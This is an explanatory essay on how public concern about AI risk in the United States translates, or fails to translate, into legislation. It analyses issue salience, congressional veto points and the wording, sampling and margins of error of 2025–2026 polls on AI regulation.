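# Public concern about AI risk and its effect on legislation

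## What does it take for a worry about AI to become a political issue?

Public concern about AI risk ranges from fear of losing a job to AI to fear of humans losing control of AI altogether. These fears are common in the United States, and large majorities want the government to act on them. But by the autumn of 2026, Congress had passed no general AI safety law. This is partly because politicians in any democracy know that many people can hold an opinion without acting on it.

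In September 2026, far more Americans called control of AI a priority when asked about it than named technology as the country's most important problem. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The same month, Gallup asked what pollsters call a most-important-problem question, in which people name the country's most important problem in their own words. The advancement of computers or technology was named by 1%, the cost of living by 13%, and government or poor leadership by 30% (Gallup, *Most Important Problem*).

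### Holding an opinion and voting on it

A person can firmly support a law on AI and still give the issue little weight when voting. Imagine a voter, Ruth, who wants a law that makes AI companies submit their systems to outside safety tests. The side she takes is the direction of her opinion. Its intensity is how firmly she holds it, and she holds it firmly enough that advertisements about American competitiveness won't change her mind. But groceries and rent have gone up, and when she chooses between candidates for Congress, she thinks about prices. AI has low salience for her, meaning that she gives it little weight compared with other issues.

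A headline number makes it easy to confuse which way people lean with how strongly they feel. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 61% of registered voters disliked political leaders who support building data centers nearby, 43% "a lot" and 18% "a little". Among people backing Democratic candidates, 58% disliked such leaders a lot and 17% a little, compared with 26% and 18% among people backing Republicans. Both groups lean the same way, but a candidate who supports a data center faces much stronger opposition from the Democrats' supporters.

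Salience needs a more exact definition, and political science has one. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, traces the word to voting research, where it meant the importance that individual voters attach to an issue when they judge candidates. In the standard model, a voter's satisfaction with a politician, U, depends on how far apart the two stand on each issue:

U = a + B × (b₁|S₁ − Q₁| + b₂|S₂ − Q₂| + …)

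S is the voter's position on an issue and Q is the politician's, so each pair of bars gives the distance between them. B is negative because distance lowers satisfaction, and a stands for a starting level. The small b's are the salience weights, which add up to one, so a voter who starts to care more about one issue must care relatively less about another.

Suppose Ruth gives prices a weight of 0.70, AI 0.05, and everything else the remaining 0.25. Candidate A agrees with her completely on AI (distance 0) but is fairly far from her on prices (0.6). Candidate B opposes her completely on AI (distance 1) but is close to her on prices (0.2). If they tie on everything else, A's weighted distance is 0.42 and B's is 0.19, so Ruth votes for B, the candidate who would block the AI law she wants. A would win her vote if AI's weight rose above about 0.21, with the extra weight taken from prices, even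 if her opinion about AI stayed the same.

Gallup's 1% is an imperfect measure of these weights. Wlezien argues that the most-important-problem question combines how important an issue is to people with how badly they think it is going. He models the size of a problem as the product of the two, and assumes people name the issue with the largest product. A voter may therefore think AI matters a great deal and still not name it, because nothing has gone badly wrong yet or because something else has gone worse. Using data for 1973 to 2000, he found that Americans named economic problems more often when the economy weakened. By the same logic, a jump in fuel prices could push AI down Gallup's list even if people cared about AI as much as before.

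Low average salience can also hide an issue public, a minority who follow one subject closely and may vote, give money or campaign on it. The idea goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse in 1964. In an explainer for Good Authority (2024), Alexander Kustov and James Dennison use issue publics to explain why some popular measures never become law. Majorities of Americans support gun control and legal immigration reform, for example, but smaller, highly motivated groups of opponents have held both back.

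Members of an issue public may vote on their issue less than the theory suggests. *More Important, but for What Exactly?*, by Leeper and Robison, examined 48 survey items from American presidential elections between 1980 and 2008. Each item recorded a person's position on an issue and how important they said it was. If the theory is right, closeness to a candidate's position should affect votes more among people who call the issue important. The effect was statistically significant in 8 of the 48 cases, when chance alone would produce two or three, and the average difference was only about 5%. An experiment in the same paper, which randomized two candidates' positions on five issues, also found little evidence of a consistent effect. So a rise in the number of voters who tell pollsters that AI is important to them is, by itself, weak evidence that their votes will change.

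Kustov and Dennison point out that people who care intensely about a subject are also more likely to contact officials, join protests and donate. These actions may affect a legislator in a safe seat sooner than a change in the vote would.

In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) discusses latent opinion, a concept from the political scientist V. O. Key. Latent opinions may not show in polls but are likely to emerge and matter later, and politicians act on their guesses about them. Zaller's example is John F. Kennedy, who believed in 1963 that voters would throw him out if he let South Vietnam fall to communism. Polls at the time showed no such depth of commitment, but Kennedy acted as if it existed, and Zaller thinks he may well have been right.

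Ruth's view of AI could be latent in this sense. A serious accident, or a challenger who ran advertisements about the incumbent's vote against safety testing, might or might not raise the weight she gives AI from 0.05 to 0.30. Zaller also discusses research by Gabriel Lenz, who found that party supporters adopt their leaders' positions on major issues and then give those positions little weight when they vote. Some of the opinion that polls measure is of this kind, and it would have little effect on votes whatever happened in the news.

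### What people are worried about

"AI risk" in a survey can mean several different things, and a law that answers one worry may do nothing for another.

Among researchers, "AI risk" often refers to loss of control, meaning AI systems that act against human wishes and that people cannot stop, with human extinction as the worst case. Many people share this fear when a pollster raises it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, noted in the same release that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm other people. The two dangers call for partly different rules, because restricting who can use a powerful system helps against criminals but does little about a system that its own developer cannot control.

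AP-NORC found about as much support for protecting workers as for keeping AI under control, but because it asked about each separately, the results don't show which matters more to people. In research from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, voters had to choose whether economic disruption or AI falling out of human control worried them more, and they leaned toward economic disruption. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reported concern that AI may take jobs, alongside optimism about scientific advances and a wish to slow AI development without stopping it.

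People do not keep these categories separate. For the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Associated Press reporters interviewed Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota. His first concern was that self-driving trucks would take jobs, including his, and he then mentioned the film *Terminator*. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah who uses AI to prepare assignments, wanted protection for children and for privacy. Either of them could sincerely tell a pollster that AI needs regulating, but a bill on testing advanced models might address neither of their main concerns.

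Data centers, the large buildings full of computers that run AI, are the most local of these worries. Residents object to what a particular building will do to their power bills, water or surroundings. They can take those objections to a county board without having any view on whether advanced AI is dangerous.

This variety of concerns makes legislating difficult. A poll finding of 80% support for "regulation" may combine people who want job protection, people who want limits on chatbots for teenagers and people who fear human extinction. Support for any one bill can be much smaller, or at least less eager.

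### What a legislator stands to lose

Legislative pressure is the political damage a legislator expects from doing nothing. The damage may be lost votes, lost donations, volunteers who stay home, or a challenger who would otherwise not have run. The legislator has to guess how likely each of these is, usually a year or more before the election.

R. Douglas Arnold's *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) is the usual starting point for thinking about how legislators guess what voters will care about. According to the reading notes on the book at adambrown.info, members of Congress first ask which alternative does more for their chances of re-election. They identify the groups that might care about a policy, including those not yet paying attention, and estimate which side each group takes or could come to take, and how strongly. If the alternatives look equally safe, members decide on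 any other grounds they like.

Even when a large majority wants AI safety rules, an incumbent may lose few votes by ignoring them. Suppose a hypothetical House district has 300,000 voters, and 80% of them, or 240,000, want such rules. If 1% of those supporters would change their vote over the issue, that is 2,400 people. Suppose half of them were going to vote against the incumbent anyway. If the other 1,200 switch to the challenger, the incumbent's margin falls by 2,400, because each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. But if there is only a one-in-four chance that these voters hear what their representative did or failed to do about an AI bill, the expected drop in the margin is 600 votes. That is enough to concern a member who won by 500 votes, but it gives one who won by 40,000 little electoral reason to act.

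Raising support from 80% to 90% in this example would add 75 votes to the expected loss. Doubling the share of supporters who would switch, from one in a hundred to two, would add 600, as would doubling the chance that they hear about it. Acting can also hurt the member if companies or party leaders oppose the bill, and the member will weigh that harm against the expected loss of votes.

### Getting a hearing, passing a law and stopping one

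The easiest thing for public concern to achieve is a place on the agenda, the short list of problems that legislators are actually working on. Hearings, speeches and new bills are signs of it. Parties usually prefer to talk about issues they "own", meaning those that voters trust them to handle better than their rivals. Neither party has much of a claim to AI. Labow reported that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans, while 39% trusted neither. Any politician can therefore take up the issue, but neither party has the usual reason to do so. Putting an issue on the agenda also takes little effort, since a member can introduce a bill and get credit for it at home while knowing that it will go no further.

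To become federal law, a bill must get past a series of veto points, the stages at which somebody can stop it. It normally goes first to a committee, a small group of members who specialize in the subject, whose chair can decline to schedule it. It then needs a majority in the full House of Representatives. In the Senate, most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to agree to end debate before a final vote, so 41 senators can block a bill that the other 59 support. Certain budget bills are exempt from this rule. Both chambers must approve the same text. The president can then veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. A bill that Congress has not passed by the end of its two-year term lapses, and its supporters have to start again.

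A bill must survive every stage to become law, so its chances at each stage multiply. If it had a 70% chance at each of five independent stages, it would have about a 17% chance of becoming law. Opponents need to block it only once, and they can often do so by delaying it, which leaves no recorded vote to hold against them. Broad but shallow public concern may be enough to get a bill a hearing but far from enough to pass it.

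State legislatures offer another route. Each state can pass its own AI law, subject to its own committees and its governor's veto, and a company that sells across the country may have to comply with the strictest of them. Congress can cancel such laws through preemption, in which a federal law or rule overrides state laws on the same subject. But preemption by statute has to get past the same committees, 60-vote rule and president as any other bill, so people who want to keep state AI rules only have to block a bill, which is easier than passing one. Public concern that is too weak to pass a federal safety law may therefore still be strong enough to protect a state law from preemption.

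Money can shift the calculation at any of these stages. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, provided it does not coordinate with the candidates. It can run advertisements telling Ruth how her representative voted on AI, which raises the political risk of doing nothing. A super PAC that opposes an AI bill can also attack the bill's sponsor without mentioning AI, for example over grocery prices, the issue that was already going to decide Ruth's vote.

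## What do polls on AI regulation measure?

American pollsters have reported support for regulating AI as high as 91%, but in 2024 one of them put Californians' support for a particular AI safety bill at 28%. Much of that gap comes from how the questions were worded, and some of it from who answered. A legislator who reads that 80% of voters want AI safety rules therefore needs to know what the pollster asked them.

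Five polls from the year before the November 2026 midterms came from different kinds of organizations. Two were from news organizations, Fox News (2026) and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). Verasight, a commercial polling firm, published *91% of U.S. Voters Want AI Regulated* (2026). The other two had sponsors with a stake in the results. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for government oversight of advanced AI, sponsored *Generic Toplines* (2026), and TechNet, an association of technology companies, sponsored *National Tracking Poll* (2025).

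| Poll | Dates and sample | What people chose between | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | May 15–18, 2026; 1,002 registered voters from a voter file | "Protecting public interests, even if it slows innovation" or "Promoting innovation, even if it increases risks to the public" | 80% to 19% |
| AI Policy Institute | January 17–21, 2026; 2,830 likely voters in ten toss-up House districts, web panels | "Regulatory guardrails" or "No regulation", each with a short description | 81% to 8%, with 11% not sure |
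| Verasight | Published April 17, 2026; 2,840 voters matched to a voter file | Levels of government regulation | 91% want some, including 57% who want significant regulation |
| The Atlanta Journal-Constitution | October 7–15, 2026; 1,000 likely voters in Georgia, by telephone | More regulation by the government, or companies regulating themselves | Nearly 70% for the government |
| TechNet | November 22–24, 2025; 1,978 registered voters | "A single national development policy" or "50 individual states mandating their own development policies" | 71% to 29% |

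These percentages measure different things. TechNet's 71% is the share of voters who want one national policy, which could be strict or could leave companies alone, so it doesn't measure support for regulation. Verasight's 91% includes everyone who wants any regulation, even people who think the present rules are enough. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens about change, and 48% wanted AI much more regulated and 27% somewhat more. That total of 75% is a better guide to the demand for new law than Verasight's 91%, though it doesn't show what people want the law to do.

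### How the options shape the answer

The Fox News poll prompted voters who answered "both" with "Well, if you had to pick", and fewer than one in two hundred ended up without an answer. Pressing people like this counts weak preferences the same as strong ones, though there is a case for it, since legislators have to choose too.

Opponents of regulation most often raise competition with China as the trade-off, and poll results on it vary widely. In December 2025, Fox News asked voters to choose between a careful approach to developing AI and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China, and eight in ten chose the careful approach. In March 2026, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters which was the bigger risk, limited regulation of AI companies or strict regulation that might let a country like China take the lead. Limited regulation was the bigger risk for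 43%, strict regulation for 33%, and 23% were not sure. Excluding those who were not sure, the split is 57% to 43%, so the "not sure" option explains only a small part of the difference from Fox News's 80–20. The rest probably comes from the alternatives offered, since hardly anyone opposes being careful but many people dislike "strict government regulations". Even so, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reported a majority for stricter rules among 2,702 registered voters who had to weigh them against losing the lead.

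Support for a policy also depends on the alternatives offered. The AI Policy Institute asked the same 2,830 voters to compare three policies, two at a time. "No regulation" meant no new rules for AI developers, with users bearing all responsibility for illegal acts. "Regulatory guardrails" meant mandatory safety measures against extreme risks. A "ban" would make it illegal, for the time being, to build AI more powerful than today's. Guardrails beat no regulation by 81% to 8%, and a ban beat no regulation by 62% to 20%. But guardrails beat a ban by 64% to 22%, so quoting only the 62% could make a ban look like most voters' first choice.

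Adding a middle option to a poll question can eliminate a majority for one of the original answers. In January, 52% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents said that states should be allowed to set their own AI rules, and 33% said they should not. In June, pollsters for the institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) asked a new sample of 1,007 likely voters and added a third answer, that states may regulate until Congress passes a federal law. Half chose the new answer, while only 20% wanted states to set their own rules without that condition and 16% wanted no state rules. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* adds the 50% to the 20% and reports that 70% want states to keep some authority. An industry group could add the 50% to the 16% and report, just as correctly, that 66% would accept federal law in place of state law.

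In the same week of November 2025, sponsors on opposite sides of the debate over federal preemption of state AI laws each found majority support for their position. TechNet's poll had no "don't know" option, and 71% of voters preferred one national policy to fifty state ones. *National AI Toplines* (2025), from the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress, offered a choice between a single national standard and a federal minimum that states could exceed. Respondents preferred the minimum by 53% to 34%, with 13% not sure. A few days earlier, the Institute for Family Studies' *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (2025) had reported that 57% opposed and 19% supported blocking state AI laws through a military spending bill. A voter who wants Congress to set strict rules and California to be free to go further could honestly have sided with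 the majority in all three polls.

Some people agree with almost any statement a pollster puts to them, a habit known as agreement bias. In its June poll, the AI Policy Institute asked voters whether they agreed with three statements, presented without arguments for or against. One was that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". Between 82% and 86% agreed. When the same voters read arguments for and against a policy before answering, support ranged from 55% to 71%. Agreement bias can't explain the whole gap, because the policies differ too. An off switch seems to have no drawbacks, whereas the two-sided questions mentioned red tape, slower innovation or competition from China.

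The wording of a poll question can also push people toward an answer. Calling a rule "common-sense" or a "guardrail" makes it sound better, and calling it "burdensome" makes it sound worse. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reported that 70% of voters opposed a ban on state AI laws, but the statement they were given said that the ban could roll back protections for children. In *National Tracking Poll #2605066* (2026), conducted for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, 81% of 750 Republican voters would let the government delay an AI system if national security experts had determined that it posed a serious threat. The question assumes that experts have already decided which systems are that dangerous, which is the hard part of such a policy. Harbath's *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* reports that 81% of voters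 want the 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection, but a person who cares only about jobs would also support that.

### Five polls on one California bill

Polls on California's SB 1047 allow a cleaner comparison because they covered the same bill within about three months. The bill would have required developers of large AI models to adopt safety protocols and undergo audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

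*California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) reported the lowest support, with 28% in favor, 46% opposed and 26% neutral among 1,005 likely voters. Those voters had just read that small startups might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they didn't carry out orders from "state bureaucrats", and that "burdensome regulations" might drive jobs out of California. They had read no argument in favor. The California Chamber of Commerce defended the question to The American Prospect, saying it came directly from language in the bill.

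Economic Security Project Action, which had co-sponsored SB 1047, published *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024). The poll covered registered voters across the country, not only Californians.

In July 2024, the AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) found 59% supporting SB 1047 and 20% opposed, using a question that gave arguments from both sides. After critics objected to polls of this kind, the institute wrote a new question with Dean Ball, a policy researcher skeptical of regulating AI. The new question described the bill's requirements, the state board it would create and the main argument on each side. The institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* found 62% in support and 25% opposed among 1,018 likely California voters. A separate USC poll also found a majority in favor.

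The jointly written question deserves the most weight because each author had a reason to resist wording that helped the other side. The bill's lead shrank from 37 points to 15 later in the same survey, as the questions came to resemble a real campaign. When voters considered a longer set of arguments, 54% agreed more with the supporters and 28% with the opponents. When they saw which politicians, newspapers, scientists and companies stood on each side, the split was 48% to 33%.

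Rosenblatt's 28% is a poor measure of what Californians thought about SB 1047 in August 2024. It may be a reasonable forecast of how they would react if they heard only the opponents' advertisements, and legislators also have to consider that reaction when deciding whether to vote for a bill.

### Answers from people who had no opinion

People can answer a poll question without already having a view on it. The political scientist Philip Converse called such answers non-attitudes. He used interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some questions, such as whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business, many people's answers switched back and forth. If people had been changing their minds gradually, their 1956 answers should have matched their 1958 answers better than their 1960 ones, but they matched both about equally well. Converse concluded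 that a minority held steady views and that many of the rest were answering more or less at random. Other scholars, including Christopher Achen in 1975, attributed much of the instability to vague questions.

Around 1980, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people whether the fictitious 1975 Public Affairs Act should be repealed. About a third gave an opinion, but far fewer did so when interviewers first asked whether they had one. The Washington Post repeated the exercise in 1995, telling some people that President Clinton wanted the act repealed and others that Republicans in Congress did. The answers divided along party lines. People were forming their opinions from cues in the question.

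Polls on AI policy often ask about matters that few respondents have thought through. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 adults, found that 33% were not sure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead on AI. Few voters can have had a considered view of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small federal office that tests AI models. In January 2026, 49% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents supported giving it a basis in law, and 28% were not sure. In June, 64% were in support.

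By then the institute had rewritten its description of the office, adding that a future administration could abolish it. The new wording may not explain the rise, because support for limits on sharing AI technology with China and other adversaries rose almost as much, from 50% to 64%, and that question had not changed. In January it came before any other question about AI, and in June it followed ten others, many of them about safety and national security. The two samples and the news also differed, so the cause is uncertain. Still, these were the two policies on which more than a quarter of voters had been unsure in January. On the other six repeated policy questions, 11% to 18% had been unsure, and support moved by five points or less. Support for guardrails over no regulation went from 81% to 78%, and for mandatory safety testing from 76% to 71%. This is roughly the pattern Converse's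 work would predict, in which opinion about obscure policies moves easily while opinion about the basic choice stays stable. General mood about AI fits the pattern less well. In January only 3% were unsure whether they were more excited or more concerned about AI, yet the share who were more concerned fell from 65% to 56% by June.

Some evidence also suggests that people support regulation before anyone proposes it to them. When 1,087 adults talked about AI in their own words for Slingshot Strategies' *FOCUS POLL* (2026), the lack of regulation was among the worries they raised without prompting. A standard poll can't distinguish a supporter who has long wanted safety tests from one who first considered the matter when asked.

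People may also have firm opinions about AI but mean different things by it. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* compares two polls from 2025. Ipsos asked about "products and services using artificial intelligence" and found Americans almost evenly split on whether the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, while Pew found far more people concerned about AI than excited. Second Raven repeated one of the polls with 500 adults, interviewed them about their answers, and concluded that they did not all have the same kind of AI in mind. Someone who likes a phone's translation app but fears autonomous weapons could respond positively to Ipsos and still tell Pew they were concerned.

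### Experiments on what people will trade

Polls from different sponsors differ in too many ways to show the effect of any one word, but an experiment can vary one feature at a time. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented packages whose features vary at random. It was run in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in seven countries, including 2,012 in the United States. Each person saw nine pairs of proposed AI regulations. The proposals varied in whether they would strengthen "people's safety against AI harms" or technological innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally. Before choosing, people read about both the benefits and the risks of AI.

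A safety proposal was 12 percentage points more likely to win than an innovation proposal. This effect was about four times as large as the effect of who wrote the rules or whether the rules were national. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and it did not differ between people on the left and right.

The 12-point gap and the 61-point gap that Fox News reported measure different things. The 12-point gap means that safety proposals won about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%. In roughly 43% of the pairs, though, both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose could not decide the choice. Where the purposes differed, the safety proposal must have won about 60% of the time. A few inattentive people clicking at random would pull that figure toward 50%, and the American figure was probably a little higher than the average for all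 seven countries. Even so, a lead of about three to two is much smaller than the four to one that Fox News found. One likely reason is that nobody in the experiment had to endorse innovation "even if it increases risks to the public". They were offered better technology under some form of regulation, which is easier to support.

Another approach is to give people the opposing case and see how many change sides. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports on 1,202 adults who read a briefing and arguments that experts from both sides had reviewed. The proposal would require AI programs that make important decisions about people, for example in hiring or health care, to pass a government test before use. Between 59% and 69% found the arguments against it convincing, including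 the claim that so much caution would hurt innovation. Between 77% and 84% found the arguments in favor convincing, and in the end 79% supported the test. So most of these supporters had heard a decent case against their view, though not from a party leader or a candidate they liked, which is how voters usually hear such arguments.

TechNet asked voters to choose between one national policy and fifty state policies, showed them a series of statements that nearly all favored a national standard, and then asked again. Support for a national policy rose from 71% to 75%. There was no comparison group, since everybody saw the statements, but a four-point gain suggests that one-sided arguments don't change opinion much. Messages can still have some effect, even when they have little to do with safety. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta,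 2025) reports an experiment with 2,142 Americans in which positive messages about AI's environmental impact lowered support for regulating it.

### Samples and margins of error

A margin of error covers only the luck of the draw. Suppose that a pollster picks 1,000 voters at random and that half of them support an AI bill. With p as the share in support and n as the number of people, the usual 95% margin is

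1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/1,000) = 0.031

or 3.1 percentage points. If the pollster repeated the exercise many times, about 95 samples in 100 would come within 3.1 points of the true figure. For a subgroup of 250, such as the independents in the sample, the margin is 6.2 points. For the gap between two subgroups of 250 it is about 8.8 points, so a finding of 56% among independents and 49% among Republicans could reflect no real difference.

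Actual margins are usually wider. Pollsters give extra weight to people from groups that answered too rarely, and the more uneven the weights, the less information the sample contains. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reports a "design effect" of 1.68, which means that its sample of 1,330 adults is about as precise as 790 people picked purely at random. The same design effect would raise the margins in the example from 3.1 to 4.0 points and from 6.2 to 8.0. AP-NORC (2026) reports similar margins of 3.8 points for 1,117 adults and 8.7 for the 219 independents among them. Fox News and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution report about 3 points for 1,000 voters, which is what the simple formula produces. Their polls look more precise than AP-NORC's at least partly because the margins are calculated differently.

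Poll results can also be less reliable for subgroups. The AI Policy Institute's *Generic Crosstabs* (2026) breaks the January poll down by House district, with between 248 and 300 people in each. In Michigan's 7th district, 65% of the 248 voters polled were women, compared with 52% of the whole sample. A member of Congress from that district would learn less from these voters than from the ten districts together.

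A poll's margin of error assumes random selection and doesn't account for people who had no chance to take part. Pew Research Center recruits its panel by mailing letters to randomly selected home addresses, so nearly every adult could be chosen. Opt-in panels are made up of volunteers who take surveys online, so for these polls the margin of error is a rough guide at best. The Program for Public Consultation used opt-in panels, had a response rate of 7.9%, and still reported a range of plus or minus 3 points. Random recruitment doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Pew points out that some randomly recruited polls have missed badly in recent elections because their pollsters weighted them poorly.

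Opt-in panels also attract what Pew Research Center calls bogus respondents, who don't take the survey in good faith. They distort small percentages the most. If 4% of a sample says yes to everything, an opinion that 1% of people really hold will appear to have 5% support, while a true 80% will appear as 81%. This has little effect on the large majorities for AI regulation, but it can seriously distort a finding that a small fraction of voters hold some extreme view.

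Pollsters also have to decide whose opinion to count. Verasight found that 71% of primary voters wanted regulation, compared with 59% of general election voters and 50% of non-voters. A poll of all adults may therefore understate the pressure on legislators, who hear mostly from people who vote.

### Do sponsors manufacture the majority?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, argues in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) that advocacy polls can produce the opinions they claim to find. It criticizes a survey of 6,594 people by Blue Rose Research (2026), whose stated aim was to identify the messages about AI that win votes for Democrats. One question contrasted help for American workers with incentives for technology companies that would profit while eliminating jobs. Another described the economy as already "rigged for the elite". The survey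 also tested an advertisement claiming that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, a figure that ITIF says has no credible basis. ITIF also objects that Blue Rose Research emphasized the 69% who thought superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful, but gave little prominence to the near-even split between optimists (44%) and pessimists (41%) about AI's future.

These criticisms of that survey are fair, and similar ones apply to the polls by TechNet and for the California Chamber of Commerce. But ITIF says outright that the public's underlying anxieties are real.

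Others reply that the majorities are too consistent to be an artifact. The AI Policy Institute says they hold up across framing, party, age and gender. The institute has a stake in the issue, so polls by less interested organizations are better evidence. Fox News, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution and YouGov all found large majorities for more regulation or for putting the public's protection first. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's randomly recruited panel, 65% said the government had done too little about AI. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, used the demanding phrase "strictly regulate" and found that 58% agreed, with little difference between the parties.

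Some of the best evidence comes from a poll by the advocacy group Demand Progress, which asked the same voters two nearly identical questions, one about AI and one about business in general. On business, 45% worried more that the government would regulate too much and 44% that it would regulate too little. On AI, only 21% worried more about too much regulation and 68% about too little. If the sample or the question format had favored regulation, the answers about business should have leaned the same way.

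Poll sponsors seem to inflate the majority for AI regulation rather than create it. The most favorable questions get 80% support or more, while tougher or more neutral ones mostly get between 55% and 70%. None of the 17 questions TechNet asked voters was whether the government should regulate AI more or less.

### What holds up when the wording changes

Most Americans prefer some binding rules for AI companies to none. They also choose safety over speed when asked to pick one, though the margins vary widely. Majorities in both parties usually agree. Even in Georgia, where the gap between the parties was wide, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution found that 61% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats wanted the government to do more. Among specific policies, testing AI systems before release has the most robust support, at 59% to 79% in questions that also gave the case against it.

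Opinion about who should regulate AI is much less settled. When Fox News asked voters about the technology industry, the federal government and the states separately, more than 80% gave each at least some responsibility. Asked which they trusted most, 28% chose the industry, 26% the states, 24% Congress and 11% the president. In Verasight's poll, 43% assigned primary responsibility for AI safety to companies and 28% to the government. International rules also lack a firm majority. Fox News found voters split 51% to 49% on coordinating with other countries, and the Americans in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment showed no clear preference.

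Support is also divided when people choose among particular measures. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) surveyed 1,000 adults, who could select as many of seven answers as they liked. Safety testing was not among the options. Only 9% wanted policymakers to do nothing, but no policy got more than 40%. The most popular was a tax on AI companies and data centers to fund a dividend for all Americans.

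### Reading an AI poll

- Read the whole question and every answer on offer. Percentages from questions with different alternatives can't be compared directly.
- Check whether people could say that they weren't sure, and how many did. Above about a quarter, expect the result to move.
- Look for a cost. Support for a rule with no stated drawback is close to a maximum.
- See what came earlier in the questionnaire, especially if the sponsor published only some of the results.
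- Find out who paid, then look for the same question from someone with the opposite interest.
- Check whether the sample consists of adults, registered voters or likely voters, and whether the pollster selected them at random or they volunteered.
- For a state, district or party, find the size of the subgroup. With 250 people, ignore gaps of less than about ten points.

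## How much does AI matter to voters compared with other issues?

In September 2026, 1% of American adults named computers or technology when Gallup asked them for the country's most important problem. In October, 44% of registered voters told Pew Research Center (2026) that AI was very important to their vote for Congress. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that in November, 56% of voters told exit pollsters that AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in that vote. All three figures measure salience, and most of the difference comes from how strictly each question made people choose between AI and other issues, rather than from a rise in concern over those two months.

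Other pollsters have used methods that fall in between. *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), a poll for the news outlet Puck, had voters pick one issue from a list. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* ranked 39 issues by importance. AP's *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* covered a poll on what Congress should put first.

| Measure | Pollster and date | Result for AI | Other issues on the same measure |
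|---|---|---|---|
| Most important problem, in people's own words | Gallup, September 2026 | 1% ("advancement of computers/technology") | Government or poor leadership 30%, cost of living 13% |
| One choice from a list of 16 | Puck, July 2026 | 2% | Cost of living 29%, political corruption 17% |
| Ranking of 39 issues | Blue Rose Research, early 2026 | 29th, with the largest rise in a year | |
| High priority for the next Congress | AP-NORC, October 2026 | About 40% (new laws regulating AI) | Lowering the cost of living about 80%, ending the Iran war about 70% |
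| Importance to the vote, each issue rated separately | Pew Research Center, October 2026 | 44% "very important", 11th of 16 | Economy 84%, future of democracy 73% |
| Factor in the vote | Exit poll, November 2026 | 23% crucial and 33% major (AI and data centers) | Cost of living and corruption, each about 90% crucial or major |

### Problems people name themselves

Gallup's interviewers telephone people and ask, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Coders then sort the replies into categories. In July, according to Gallup's *Consumption Habits* (2026), the replies of 1,200 adults added up to 133% because some people named more than one problem. At least two-thirds must have given only one answer. For most people, then, the question records the first problem that comes to mind and misses a second or third worry.

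AI has barely registered since November 2025. The technology category stood at 1% in December, April, August and September and below half a percent in the other seven months (the earliest months are in Gallup, 2026). In a sample of 1,200, 1% is about 12 people and half a percent is six, so the rise in August could reflect the answers of just a few people.

Some worries about AI may be counted under other categories. A person who answers "AI is taking our jobs" could be placed under technology or unemployment, depending on the coder. Small changes in wording can also move many people between categories. In an open-ended question, AP-NORC (2025) asked 1,146 adults to name up to five problems they wanted the government to work on in 2026. According to AP-NORC's *2026* (2025), mentions of inflation fell from 29% to 17% in a year while mentions of the cost of living rose from 8% to 18%, probably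 because people were using a different term for much the same problem.

Some people worried about AI may have been counted under jobs, but that would add little to AI's share in Gallup's data. In September, 1% of adults named jobs, so even if all of them were thinking of AI, the total would be only about 2%. The possible undercount is larger in AP-NORC's data, where 3% (27 people) gave answers in the combined category for technology, social media and AI, and 14% mentioned unemployment or jobs. If everyone who mentioned jobs had AI in mind, AI could have reached 17%. But 11% mentioned jobs in both December 2023 and December 2024, so most of these answers seem to reflect ordinary fear of unemployment. Adding only the three-point rise since then would put AI at around 6%, and a rise that small could be chance.

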